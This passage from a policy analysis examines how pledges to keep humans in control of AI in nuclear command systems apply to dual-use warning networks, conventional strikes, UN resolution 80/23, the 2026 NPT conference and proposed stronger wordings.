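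The joint paper of 2022 handles this case better because it refers to "sovereign decisions", and a general who lawfully decides for the United States makes a sovereign decision as much as a president does. The information that reaches the general therefore has to remain under human control. But the same wording does not require an elected leader to make the choice.

The word "sovereign" does seem to exclude a decision that belongs to another state. A British letter that placed a submarine under American command would test this, because the prime minister's transfer of the submarine would be a sovereign British decision, but an American would then choose whether to fire. The reverse happened in 1964, when Johnson approved the release of American nuclear air-defence weapons to Canadian forces in the event of a surprise attack or a state of war. One could call the release a sovereign American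 decision and the firing a sovereign Canadian one, or say that neither was fully sovereign. American instructions of that period also mention sovereignty, but as a limit on the United States. They made nuclear use from foreign territory subject to agreements with "the government exercising sovereignty" there.

The most useful phrase for automatic systems is "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions, in section 1638. A positive action is something a person does, such as sending a message or turning a key. Failing to press a stop button is not one, so the phrase excludes a system that launches unless somebody objects. It also excludes a system that a president activates and then leaves alone, if activation counts as the decision and the launch as its execution. A government might reply that switching the system on is the positive action, but then one act would be both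 the decision and its execution, which the statute treats as separate.

The phrase does not require the person who acts to exercise judgment. A commander who had received the "Furtherance" orders before October 1968 and obeyed them by sending the launch message would have taken a positive human action in executing a presidential decision. Vaddi's reading adds a regional commander to the loop but does not give that commander a choice.

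None of these arrangements requires AI. The trigger that Surikov described consisted of seismic, light and radiation sensors connected to a launcher, and engineers could have built it with 1970s electronics and a few fixed rules. A letter in a submarine's safe contains no software. The three wordings still apply to such arrangements because none is limited to AI. Section 1638 is limited to AI, so its policy would not cover an automatic trigger that the Pentagon built from pressure gauges and relays, even though the trigger would go against the principle that Congress named in that section.

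## Command systems shared with conventional forces

American missile-warning satellites detect the heat of any large rocket, whether it carries a nuclear warhead, a conventional warhead or a weather satellite. Their data can help a president decide on nuclear retaliation or help an air-defence crew shoot down a conventional missile. Specialists use the term "dual-use" for systems that serve both nuclear and conventional operations.

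In a 2022 joint paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control over actions critical to informing and executing decisions "concerning nuclear weapons employment". Whether the pledge covers a shared system's output therefore depends on the decision it informs, not on the equipment. A satellite report that goes only to an air-defence battery informs a decision about firing an interceptor, so the pledge does not cover it. If the same report goes to the commander of NORAD, it may help a president decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the pledge could apply.

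This works for a single report but not for the software that produces both. Suppose engineers remove an operator's check because air-defence crews need data within seconds. If NORAD receives data from the same program, the engineers have also unintentionally removed a human from nuclear warning. To keep its promise, a government would have to treat shared software as nuclear whenever a nuclear decision depends on it. The pledge would then also restrict many conventional systems, which most armed forces would probably resist.

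### How the systems became entangled

These connections are usually called "entanglement." The Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* uses the term for missiles and aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, for nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or support, and for non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems.

*Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Hersman, Younis and colleagues) describes American nuclear and conventional warning and intelligence systems as largely separate until about 1990. Nuclear sensors watched for a nuclear attack, and other systems served commanders in the field. In the 1991 Gulf War, American commanders used strategic systems to help direct precision strikes, and they did so again in Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States stopped using some nuclear-only communications systems, including a low-frequency radio system and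 rockets that could broadcast launch orders. Its Milstar and AEHF communications satellites came to serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Every nuclear command, control and communications asset mentioned in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review was dual-use, except the controls on the weapons' delivery systems.

Nuclear and conventional forces came to share command systems mainly for convenience, lower cost and flexibility. The systems' earlier separation was incomplete, since they already shared locations during the Cold War (Peczeli and Bahney 2021).

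The physicist James Acton has made the most detailed argument that this is dangerous. Acton (2018) argued in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* that a state at war may attack an enemy's dual-use system to win the conventional fight and damage its nuclear command system as a side effect. He calls this an "incidental attack". In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) gave four reasons why the risk was growing. Non-nuclear weapons were getting better at hitting command systems. Nuclear forces relied more on dual-use equipment. Cost-cutting after the Cold War had left the American system with fewer backups. And China, Russia and the United States were all developing plans for conventional war that included attacks on the other side's command systems.

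Conventional systems are also becoming dual-use. Hypersonic gliders and long-range cruise missiles can evade traditional early-warning sensors, so Hersman and colleagues expect the United States may need conventional sensors to help warn of a nuclear attack. A surveillance drone bought for a regional war could then supply evidence for a decision about using nuclear weapons.

### Joint networks, combined planning and Golden Dome

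In China, nuclear and conventional forces probably also share command posts. Su and colleagues report that joint theatre command posts are thought to collect and analyse data from China's early-warning satellites and radars. Theatre commands would also direct a conventional war, so their headquarters would be obvious targets.

The Pentagon has been building a network, called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that nuclear command and control would operate in parts of it. A change to the routing software in such a network could affect messages to both a tank brigade and a nuclear command post.

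American planners also deliberately combine nuclear and conventional operations. Under what the Pentagon calls conventional-nuclear integration, conventional forces prepare to keep fighting after nuclear use and to support nuclear missions. A fighter might, for example, destroy the air-defence radars along a nuclear bomber's route. That strike uses no nuclear weapon, but it may be critical to executing the president's order, so the loop wording would cover it. The wording would not cover an identical strike made a day earlier to help a conventional bomber. If one AI program recommended both strikes, the United States would be committed to keeping a human in the loop only for the strike supporting the nuclear bomber, and the program might not have information about which bomber would follow.

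Golden Dome, the US missile defence system that President Trump ordered in January 2025, raises a similar problem. The order calls for defences against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, including interceptors in space that could hit a missile while its engines are still burning. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes, so designers have a strong reason to let software decide when to fire. None of the nuclear pledges clearly requires a human to approve firing a non-nuclear interceptor, since that is not a decision to use nuclear weapons.

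The pledge on "informing" covers reports to the president on whether an interception succeeded, because they can affect the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president may choose to wait after learning that the defences destroyed both incoming missiles, but not after learning that one got through. If the same software also guides the interceptors, the pledge does not cover that function.

The order also calls for ways to defeat missile attacks before launch. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, that could mean conventional strikes or cyberattacks on nuclear missiles. The American pledges cover the president's nuclear decisions, so they do not cover such an operation unless it informs or helps carry out one of those decisions.

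### A conventional strike on a warning network

Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war over Taiwan. American planners use an AI program that the Pentagon has cleared for conventional targeting. To protect American aircraft, it recommends striking a communications hub that passes radar data to Chinese air-defence missiles. The hub also carries early-warning data to the leadership in Beijing, but the program's database lists it only as air-defence equipment. An officer checks the location and the likely civilian casualties, a lawyer approves the strike, and an aircraft destroys the hub.

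The case is invented, but the shared equipment is plausible. Acton notes that radars in China's air-defence system help protect both its nuclear and conventional forces.

Officers in Beijing would know that part of their warning network had failed, but not why the Americans had targeted the hub. They might conclude that an attack on China's nuclear forces was next. Acton thinks China would be more likely to make nuclear threats or disperse its mobile missiles than to use nuclear weapons at once. But American officers might mistake dispersal for preparations to attack, and each side's precautions could then alarm the other.

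The danger would be greater if China relied on launch under attack, because losing its warning could make its leaders fear losing their missiles too. In 2019, Acton thought China was considering this posture but was more likely to adopt it temporarily in a crisis than to maintain it every day. A year later, Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile officer quoted by Su and colleagues, wrote that China could already retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed.

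American leaders could misread an attack too. If American defences were shooting down Russian conventional missiles over Europe, Russia might attack the early-warning system that guided those defences. Acton notes that Washington could take this as preparation for a limited nuclear strike on the United States. American strategy also aims to limit the damage of a nuclear war by finding and intercepting enemy missiles. If the sensors for this were failing, a president might feel pressure to act while the damage could still be limited.

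In the Taiwan case, no nuclear pledge covers the program's recommendation. The loop wording applies to the American president's nuclear decisions, and the president has made none. The Lima sentence applies to a decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Americans used a conventional weapon. In the joint paper, the three governments were surely writing about their own decisions, although the phrase "sovereign decisions" does not specify whose. Even if the phrase included China's, destroying a warning system is not "informing" China's leaders in any ordinary sense. If Xi then ordered a nuclear strike, a human would have made that decision as well.

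An officer and a lawyer had already approved the strike without knowing that the hub carried nuclear warning data, so adding another human would not necessarily help.

A hypothetical example shows how much that information could matter. Suppose the program estimates that destroying the hub will save 40 American lives and destroying a purely conventional target will save 30, so it recommends the hub. If striking the hub adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a nuclear attack that kills a million people, the expected loss is 100 lives, ten times the hub's estimated advantage. The hub is the better target only if the added chance is below 1 in 100,000.

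Nobody can estimate the chance of nuclear war precisely, so adding a score for nuclear risk to the program would make its recommendations look more exact than they are. A simpler safeguard would be a list of facilities that the program may not recommend without review by a senior officer who knows about nuclear risks. The list would depend on good intelligence, though, and outsiders know less about the Chinese and Russian systems than about the American one.

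A human staff could easily make the same mistake. In 2018, Acton wrote that managing these risks tended to fall "between the bureaucratic cracks in the Pentagon". AI makes the problem worse if it produces targets faster than reviewers can check what else each one is used for. It could also help, because software with the right data could flag every shared facility, including those a tired officer might miss.

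Some analysts think the danger is overstated. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that states have attacked dual-capable systems without causing a nuclear war. It also suggests that leaders may avoid attacking such systems because the risk is too great, which would make entanglement a deterrent. Entanglement might deter a leader who knows that a target is shared, but it offers little protection in the Taiwan case, where the people approving the strike did not know.

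### Cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and drones

The war in Ukraine provides the best real evidence so far. Su and colleagues report that in 2024 and 2025 AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which supports the sceptics. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed these attacks with a strike that disarmed Russia. Chinese leaders might be much less confident that the United States could not follow similar attacks with a disarming strike on China.

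Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so a promise by nuclear-armed states to keep their own nuclear decisions under human control cannot cover attacks like these, even if a drone picks its target without human help. The same would apply to Japan and other American allies in East Asia, which Su and colleagues think may seek cyber and electronic weapons that could disrupt an enemy's nuclear command system.

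In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike targeted the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. Su and colleagues, citing a Pakistani research center, describe the missiles as having AI-based guidance and target recognition. India later pledged that decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control, but this pledge would not have covered the strike because the missile was conventional. Yet Pakistan had less than a minute to judge whether the missile was nuclear.

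AI could also make cyberattacks on nuclear command systems more effective. A dialogue between Chinese and American experts, which Su and colleagues summarize, identified several risks. Spies might enter a nuclear network only to gather intelligence, an attack on a system with civilian uses might accidentally affect nuclear operations, or a third party might stage an attack to provoke a war. A defender who finds an intruder's software may not be able to tell whether it is meant to copy data or to shut the network down. If an AI agent chose its own route through the network, even the attackers might not know it had reached a nuclear system.

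Anti-satellite weapons could cause the same confusion. Some of the most important warning and communications satellites orbit very high, and Acton describes Russia and China as developing weapons that could reach them. New conventional weapons may also give the United States a reason to attack such satellites. Warning satellites would probably be the best way to detect long-range gliders, so an American conventional glider would give Russian satellites, and perhaps Chinese ones, a role in conventional defence that they may not have had before. A program used to find ways to get the glider through could reasonably recommend blinding those satellites.

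Collecting information can make such attacks more tempting to a state even before it plans one. *On the Radar* warns that some information could encourage the state that collects it to move first, for example with precision strikes on dual-use delivery systems. It could also lead that state to disperse its own nuclear weapons as a precaution, which the other side might see as escalation. AI that tracked an enemy's mobile missile launchers could encourage such precision strikes.

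Some governments have threatened a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on their nuclear command systems. The United States said in 2018 that it would consider one. Acton thought this threat was disproportionate and that an enemy might dismiss it as bluster. But if the threat is sincere, the United States has accepted that a conventional attack could lead to nuclear use. Its pledge of human control still does not cover its conventional attacks on others.

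### Whether the systems could be separated

Separate command systems for nuclear and conventional forces would make it much easier to apply the pledges and to avoid incidental attacks. Separation would be expensive because the United States would have to buy and operate extra satellites, radios and ground stations, and lower cost was one reason for combining the systems. Acton considers two alternatives to the present system: equipment reserved for nuclear operations, and large numbers of cheaper, less capable assets. Both involve trade-offs, and Acton does not claim to know which arrangement is best.

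Nuclear and conventional early warning may be impossible to separate fully. A heat sensor cannot detect what kind of warhead a missile carries. In January 2020, American satellites helped warn troops in Iraq that Iranian conventional missiles were on the way. No government would want to withhold such a warning from its soldiers just to reserve its satellites for nuclear missions. And if detecting new weapons requires conventional sensors, a nuclear warning system that excluded those sensors might miss an attack.

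The enemy would also have to believe that the systems were separate. China could not verify that the United States was withholding data from its conventional forces, so it would still have a reason to attack the satellites. And a state can separate only its own systems. In the Taiwan case, the shared hub was Chinese, so the Pentagon could not have separated it by changing its own networks.

Separation is more realistic for communications than for sensors. The United States has operated some nuclear-only systems for sending orders, and it could build new ones without affecting what conventional commanders can see. That would help American orders get through but would not solve the problem of shared sensors.

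Acton favours having a senior Pentagon official, probably the undersecretary of defense for policy, make sure that planners consider inadvertent escalation when they buy equipment, write war plans and manage crises. If that official's duties included AI targeting programs, someone would be responsible for checking whether a conventional target also served nuclear forces, a check that none of the pledges requires.

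### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

A promise about military AI in general could cover conventional strikes without anyone having to separate the systems. Trump and Xi may have made one when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The main account of it comes from Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, who described it on the television channel CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of the promise from that interview:

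- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The first version covers every military decision that AI makes, while the other two cover only major actions or operations. Together, they could form a rule that humans must take some part in every decision and that AI may never carry out a major action alone. But Bessent was speaking in an interview and may have meant the same thing each time.

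All three versions cover more kinds of action than the Lima sentence but require less of the human. Biden and Xi affirmed "control", whereas Bessent spoke only of humans being "involved", a weaker term. The phrase "decisions that SI makes" also seems to imply that the machine decides.

"Major" could refer to the size of an action or to its possible consequences. A single drone attack on a warning radar is small, but its consequences might make it one of the most important events of a war. "Launched" is also ambiguous. If a president approves an air campaign, a human has been involved in launching it, and a government could argue that the thousands of strikes within the campaign need no further approval.

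The table applies Bessent's two "major" versions to four attacks during a war that a president has already approved, on the assumption that each attack counts as a separate action.

| Attack | Human role | If "major" means large | If "major" means grave in its possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike on the shared hub | An officer approves the target | Not covered | Covered, and met |
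| AI agent shuts down a warning computer | A commander starts the agent, which picks the computer | Not covered | Covered; met only if starting the agent counts |
| Software jams a warning satellite | An operator sets the rules in advance | Not covered | Covered; met only if setting the rules counts |
| Drone attacks a warning radar | A crew launches the drone, which picks the radar | Not covered | Covered; met only if the launch counts |

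Even on the broadest reading, the understanding would not have prevented the strike on the hub, because humans were involved in it. It could rule out some attacks in which a machine chose a nuclear warning system as a target on its own, if the two governments judged "major" by consequences and required a human to approve the particular target.

The Chinese government has not confirmed even this much. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. After the Lima meeting, by contrast, both governments published the same key words. Nine days after the meeting in Shenzhen, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi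 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

Bessent's account is reasonable evidence that the two presidents discussed the subject and that the American side believed they agreed, because he is a cabinet member and had just returned from the meeting. But he is responsible for economic policy, not the armed forces, and a paraphrase on television cannot settle what "major" or "involved" means. China could deny having accepted his words without contradicting anything it has published. American critics could hold the administration to them, though officials could answer that Bessent was only summarizing.

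The understanding may still become more useful. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. After a strike like the one on the hub, American officials could use such a channel to explain that they had been attacking air defences, although Chinese officials might not believe them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the promise in writing.

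## Broader wordings that were proposed, and the arguments over them

Most pledges by nuclear-armed states cover the decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, or the actions that inform and carry out that decision. States without nuclear weapons have tried to extend human control to the whole command system. Their most ambitious success is resolution 80/23, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it.

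### What resolution 80/23 demands

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025 on the text of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until the weapons are gone. The demand covers systems "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", so it also applies to older, rule-based automation. It is not legally binding, despite the verb "demands".

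Mexico's demand names systems instead of decisions, which avoids several difficulties in the pledges. Satellites, radars and the software that merges their data are part of NC3 as the Pentagon uses the term, so the demand covers them whether or not they "inform" a decision or their role is "critical". A warning satellite that also serves air defence remains part of NC3 whichever crew is using its data. Software that drafts strike plans in peacetime is also covered, because the Pentagon counts planning among the functions of NC3. China could read the demand more narrowly, since it uses the term mainly for software.

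The resolution covers more of the chain than the 2022 loop wording but requires less of the human at each point, because a government can more easily claim control over a system than over each of its actions. Suppose the commander of a warning center can switch off any program there, and one program discards faint signals without showing them to anyone. The government could still say that the commander controls and oversees the center. The 2022 loop wording would require a person to take part in discarding the signals, if that action was critical.

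An automatic trigger like the one Soviet engineers designed would violate the resolution more clearly than it would violate the Lima sentence. The leader who switched it on might have made the decision, but no human would control the system after the leader died. Pre-delegation to a general would be consistent with the resolution, because the Assembly did not specify which human must be in control.

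In the second paragraph, the Assembly urged "nuclear-weapon States" to publish policies that put human control into practice and to affirm that command systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". A state that explained how its control works in practice would go further than any of the pledges. But the NPT defines "nuclear-weapon States" narrowly, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could say the paragraph was not addressed to them.

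The verb "initiate" is also ambiguous. Software that detects missiles and alerts the officers who call the president has in a sense initiated a decision, since there would be no decision to make without the alert. The drafters presumably meant that software must not start a nuclear attack by itself, but their wording could also cover an ordinary alarm.

### How the nuclear-armed states explained their votes

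Six nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, North Korea and Israel. The other three opponents were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Pakistan, India and China abstained.

Russia raised three objections when it explained its vote in the First Committee, where the General Assembly debates disarmament, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). It said that discussion of AI in nuclear forces should cover strategic stability as a whole and take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons. It called the draft premature. It also said that governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment could be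 interpreted in different ways.

India explained its abstention on 3 November 2025, three months before its pledge in Geneva. Its delegate said that humans would take "decisions to use nuclear weapons", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). This wording is narrower than that of the later pledge, which covers decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons. Like Russia, India thought some of the concepts needed more work. It added that AI might improve NC3 and that governments should not stigmatize a whole technology.

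A commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS summarizes the other explanations. France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they could not support a text that left out the potential benefits of AI for NC3, and China gave similar reasons. Pakistan objected that the text did not cover AI-related nuclear risks outside NC3 or account for differences in how states run their systems and what they disclose about them.

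France and the United Kingdom rejected a text whose preamble approvingly quotes their own promise. That promise was of control and involvement for "critical" actions, while the Assembly demanded control over entire systems. The objection that the text lacked praise for AI could be sincere, but it seems a small reason to vote against a non-binding text when abstaining was possible. RSIS suspects that the opponents wanted to prevent new expectations about their conduct. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, similarly infers that they were avoiding commitments that could later constrain them.

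A second vote on the same day supports this suspicion for some of them. The Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, that called for informal meetings on the subject. China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom neither opposed it nor abstained, so their difficulty was probably with the nuclear text and not with discussing military AI at the United Nations.

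*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States opposed the general resolution as a step towards a "global governance regime" for AI. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. The general resolution led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as the first such gathering under UN auspices. Resolution 80/23 created no meeting of its own, and Mexico had assured delegates that the resolution proposed no new process.

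Supporters of the text understood it differently. Australia welcomed a signal about human control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is the Lima wording and much narrower than the text. Iran praised the call for "meaningful human control", a phrase the text does not contain. Zimbabwe wanted the weapons themselves to be under "total and uncompromised human control". Switzerland voted in favour but said the text did not deal with the specific problems of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. These statements give some support to Russia's complaint about varied interpretations.

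Egypt also voted in favour, but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original ambition in an attempt to win over nuclear-armed states, which rejected the result anyway. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for autumn 2026. In early December it was still unclear whether it had adopted a follow-up.

### The paragraph that disappeared in May 2026

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a chance to adopt similar wording at their review conference in April and May 2026. The conference's final document needs consensus, so a single government can keep a sentence out. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports unusually broad early support for language on human control of NC3. Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea, Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, endorsed some version of it. Cambodia made the narrower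 statement that no state could delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

Russia called the reference unnecessary, and the conference dropped it, probably before the last round of drafting. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, list two paragraphs cut in that round, one on North Korea's weapons and the other on a Ukrainian power plant. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight over the conference, and the five recognized nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments.

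The conference did not adopt the document even after the language was dropped. Its president, Do Hung Viet, never put the final draft to a decision because the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran that Iran refused to accept. The draft would also have set up structured discussions of the nuclear powers' national reports at the next review conference, due in 2031. Other governments could have used those discussions to ask what "in the loop" or "decisive human involvement" means.

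Russia's reasons changed between October 2025, when it considered a text on the subject premature, and May 2026, when it considered one unnecessary. The two positions are compatible if Russia thinks that its own national pledge is enough and that a shared text must wait for shared definitions. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility open as a bargaining chip, but their account of the deletion names only Russia as objecting. Russia and the United States held back a common text that others could hold them to, but both made or renewed national pledges in their reports to the same conference. They would hardly have done so if they wanted to bargain with that promise later.

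### Early warning in the ban-treaty declaration

The first declaration in this series to name early warning came from countries that have no nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, at the end of their first review conference in New York, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons warned that AI and other new technologies in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could increase nuclear risks (Associated Press, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026). They called on the nine nuclear-armed states, all of which had boycotted the conference, to ensure human control.

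A government could claim that NC3 means only command posts and radio links, so a demand about NC3 leaves out its radars and satellites. Naming early warning as well removes that excuse. But the parties named early warning when they described the risk, and the report describes their demand as one for human control of the weapons. If the demand covers only weapons, a government could meet it while letting software alone judge whether an attack was under way.

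The declaration has no direct force for states outside the treaty, and none of them took part in writing it. Its main use may be as a source of wording for later texts. Mexico, for example, could add "early warning" to a General Assembly text, where nuclear-armed states would at least have to vote on it.

### A deleted clause, a summit and a bill

The nuclear clause that the United States cut from its 2023 declaration on military AI returned in softer form at the 2024 REAIM summit, but China did not endorse it. The next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, drew less support. Only 35 of the 85 governments attending endorsed its outcome. China and the United States, which had agreed on the Lima wording, were not among them, so any nuclear clause in the outcome would have lacked their support.

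In 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and other American legislators introduced a bill to stop the Pentagon from spending money on autonomous weapons that launch nuclear weapons, or select and attack targets for such launches, without "meaningful human control". The bill defined that as human control over which targets to attack and over the time, place and manner of use. Congress did not pass the bill, though later in the same term it adopted the weaker policy in section 1638.

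A spending ban is easier to enforce than a pledge, because officials who break it face legal consequences and auditors can trace the spending. This one would have ruled out a nuclear drone that selects its own targets. It would not have covered warning, assessment or the drafting of options. It might also have missed an automatic retaliation system, because a trigger wired to existing missiles would fire them at targets that planners, not the weapon, had selected.

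### Four ways to write a stronger promise

One approach is to list the functions that only people may perform. The American advisory commission of 2021 proposed the shortest possible list when it said that only humans can authorize nuclear use. A longer list might reserve these acts to people:

- declaring that an attack is under way;
- approving the rules by which software discards signals of a possible attack or strike options;
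- ordering nuclear use and choosing its targets;
- releasing a launch order to the forces, recalling them and stopping further strikes.

Such a list would replace "critical" with named acts and make clear whether the promise covers warnings that never arrive and orders to stop. It could also cover pre-delegation if it specified who must give the order and when. But a person can perform an act reserved for humans without thinking, as when an officer declares an attack simply because the screen shows one, and this would still satisfy the list.

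A reliability standard addresses that weakness by setting a limit on the combined errors of people and machines. Saltini and Pan's call for measurable safety targets is a similar idea. In an invented example, a warning system produces 10 serious false alarms a year and its crews fail to catch one in 1,000. A false report of an attack then reaches the leader about once in 100 years (10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year). New software cuts the false alarms to one a year, but the crews come to trust it and now miss one in 50, so the leader gets a false report about once in 50 years (1 × 0.02 = 0.02 a year). The whole system is half as safe even though the software produces a tenth as many false alarms. Compliance with the pledges would not change, because the same people would still be in the loop.

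Proving that a system meets such a standard is difficult. If a system fails at a rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing no failure in *T* years is about e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that false reports reach the leader less than once in 10,000 years, a state would need about 30,000 years without one. It could test the crews more quickly by planting false alarms. About 3,000 surprise drills without a miss would show with the same confidence that crews miss fewer than one false alarm in 1,000, which would take almost six years at ten drills a week. But crews who know that most alarms are drills may be more sceptical than they would be during a war.

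A third proposal would require independent warning channels. A state could promise that nobody will tell its leader an attack is confirmed on the evidence of only one channel. Channels would count as separate only if they shared no sensors, software or training data, which would close the gap created by a shared classifier. The United States already compares satellite data with radar, so its main new task would be keeping the software separate. States with only one kind of sensor could not confirm an attack before impact, so they would have to wait for explosions or not make the pledge.

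A minimum decision time would help a leader or supervisor who has a veto but no time to use it. In *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, Karim (2026) reports the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto's warning that fast AI could shorten the time for deliberation. The Assembly expressed the same fear in the preamble of resolution 80/23 but made no demand about time. The 2022 joint paper mentions leaders having enough time but gives no figure.

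Guaranteeing the leader a minimum time to decide is partly a promise to give up launch under attack, at least against some attacks. Against a missile from Russia, a 15-minute minimum would use all the time not needed for radar confirmation and the launch itself. Against one from a nearby submarine, even a one-minute minimum would make it impossible to launch before impact. Many critics of launch under attack would welcome this, but a government that wants to keep the option would refuse, or choose a minimum too short to protect anyone.

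| Proposal | Gap it would close | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| List of functions reserved to humans | Undefined "critical" actions; filtered warnings and options; recall | People who approve without checking |
| Reliability standard for people and machines together | Automation bias; software that improves while the system gets worse | Proof that a very low rate of error is real |
| Independent warning channels | One hidden error behind several apparent confirmations | Errors from shared intelligence; states with one kind of sensor |
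| Minimum decision time | A human who is present but has no time to refuse | A leader who uses the time badly |

None of the four wordings would cover a conventional strike on another state's warning network. Governments would need a separate promise about each other's command systems, such as a promise that a person who knows the target may have a nuclear role will review the strike.

### How exact a promise should be

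People in this debate often confuse how much of the chain a promise covers with how exactly it defines the human's part. Resolution 80/23 covers a great deal of the chain but is vague, while a minimum decision time is exact but covers only one stage. The Lima sentence is both narrow and fairly vague.

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for vagueness. An enemy could use a published list of critical steps to choose which computer to attack or which sensor to deceive, and would learn from a published minimum decision time how long the other side's missiles will stay in their silos. The Assembly allowed for this concern by asking states only to inform others "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security". But secrecy is a better reason to withhold technical details than to withhold principles. The United States has already published that it compares two kinds of sensor, that only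 the president can order nuclear use, and how many officers must turn their keys. It could promise, without revealing its rules for discarding warnings, that a person will approve every one of them.

The evidence is mixed on the claim that vague wording also attracts more signatures. China accepted the short Lima sentence and not the longer Western wording, which suggests that asking for less does help. But no nuclear-armed state supported resolution 80/23, which was about as vague as a text on the subject can be, and Russia did not accept the softer language at the 2026 NPT conference. These states seem to have resisted wide coverage, or any common text, more than exact definitions. Russia and India even complained that the concepts were not clear enough. A narrow and exact promise, such as a ban on automatic launch that defines "automatic", might therefore have a better chance than another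 broad and vague one. That is a guess, since no nuclear-armed state has voted on such a text.

Governments also want room for useful AI. ORF lists faster and more accurate processing, better early warning and fewer false alarms as potential benefits. It cites a comparison of American, Chinese and Russian writing in which all three associate AI with early warning, so a promise covering early warning would affect any plans those countries have for using AI there. Many supporters of broader wording also hope for such benefits. Fausto acknowledged that AI might identify threats more accurately. Australia supported the resolution but wanted it to say more about the opportunities, and Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

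This is a good argument against banning AI from NC3, which the Assembly did not demand, but a weaker argument for vague wording. An engineer who wants to install a better radar classifier cannot tell from "control and oversight" whether a human must approve each detection. Officials might forbid the classifier out of caution or carelessly let it replace the crew. An exact rule could say that software may flag and rank signals, but people must be able to see the raw data and declare the attack. The engineer could then install the classifier knowing that it was allowed.

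Compliance would also be hard to check. No government will let a rival inspect the code in its warning centers, and even an inspector who saw the code could not be sure that the same version would run the next day. ORF reports that states favoring disarmament see this as a danger in itself, because rivals who cannot tell how far AI has spread will assume the worst. Defenders of vague wording can reply that exact promises would then give false comfort, since a state might rely on a rival's promised 15 minutes and discover in a war that it never existed.

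Vague promises are just as hard to check, however, and they are harder to apply at home. A country's own engineers, commanders, lawyers and auditors are the people most likely to apply a pledge. They have access to the secret systems, and an exact rule gives them something to test. If the rule lists steps that may not be automated, a member of a review board can object to a proposal to automate one of them. A pledge of "human control" gives that member much less basis for objecting. Some promises also carry little risk even if a rival cheats. A state that requires a human to order every launch loses no deterrent as long as some of its leaders and weapons would survive an attack. But a state that kept to a minimum decision time while its rival did not could lose its land-based missiles.

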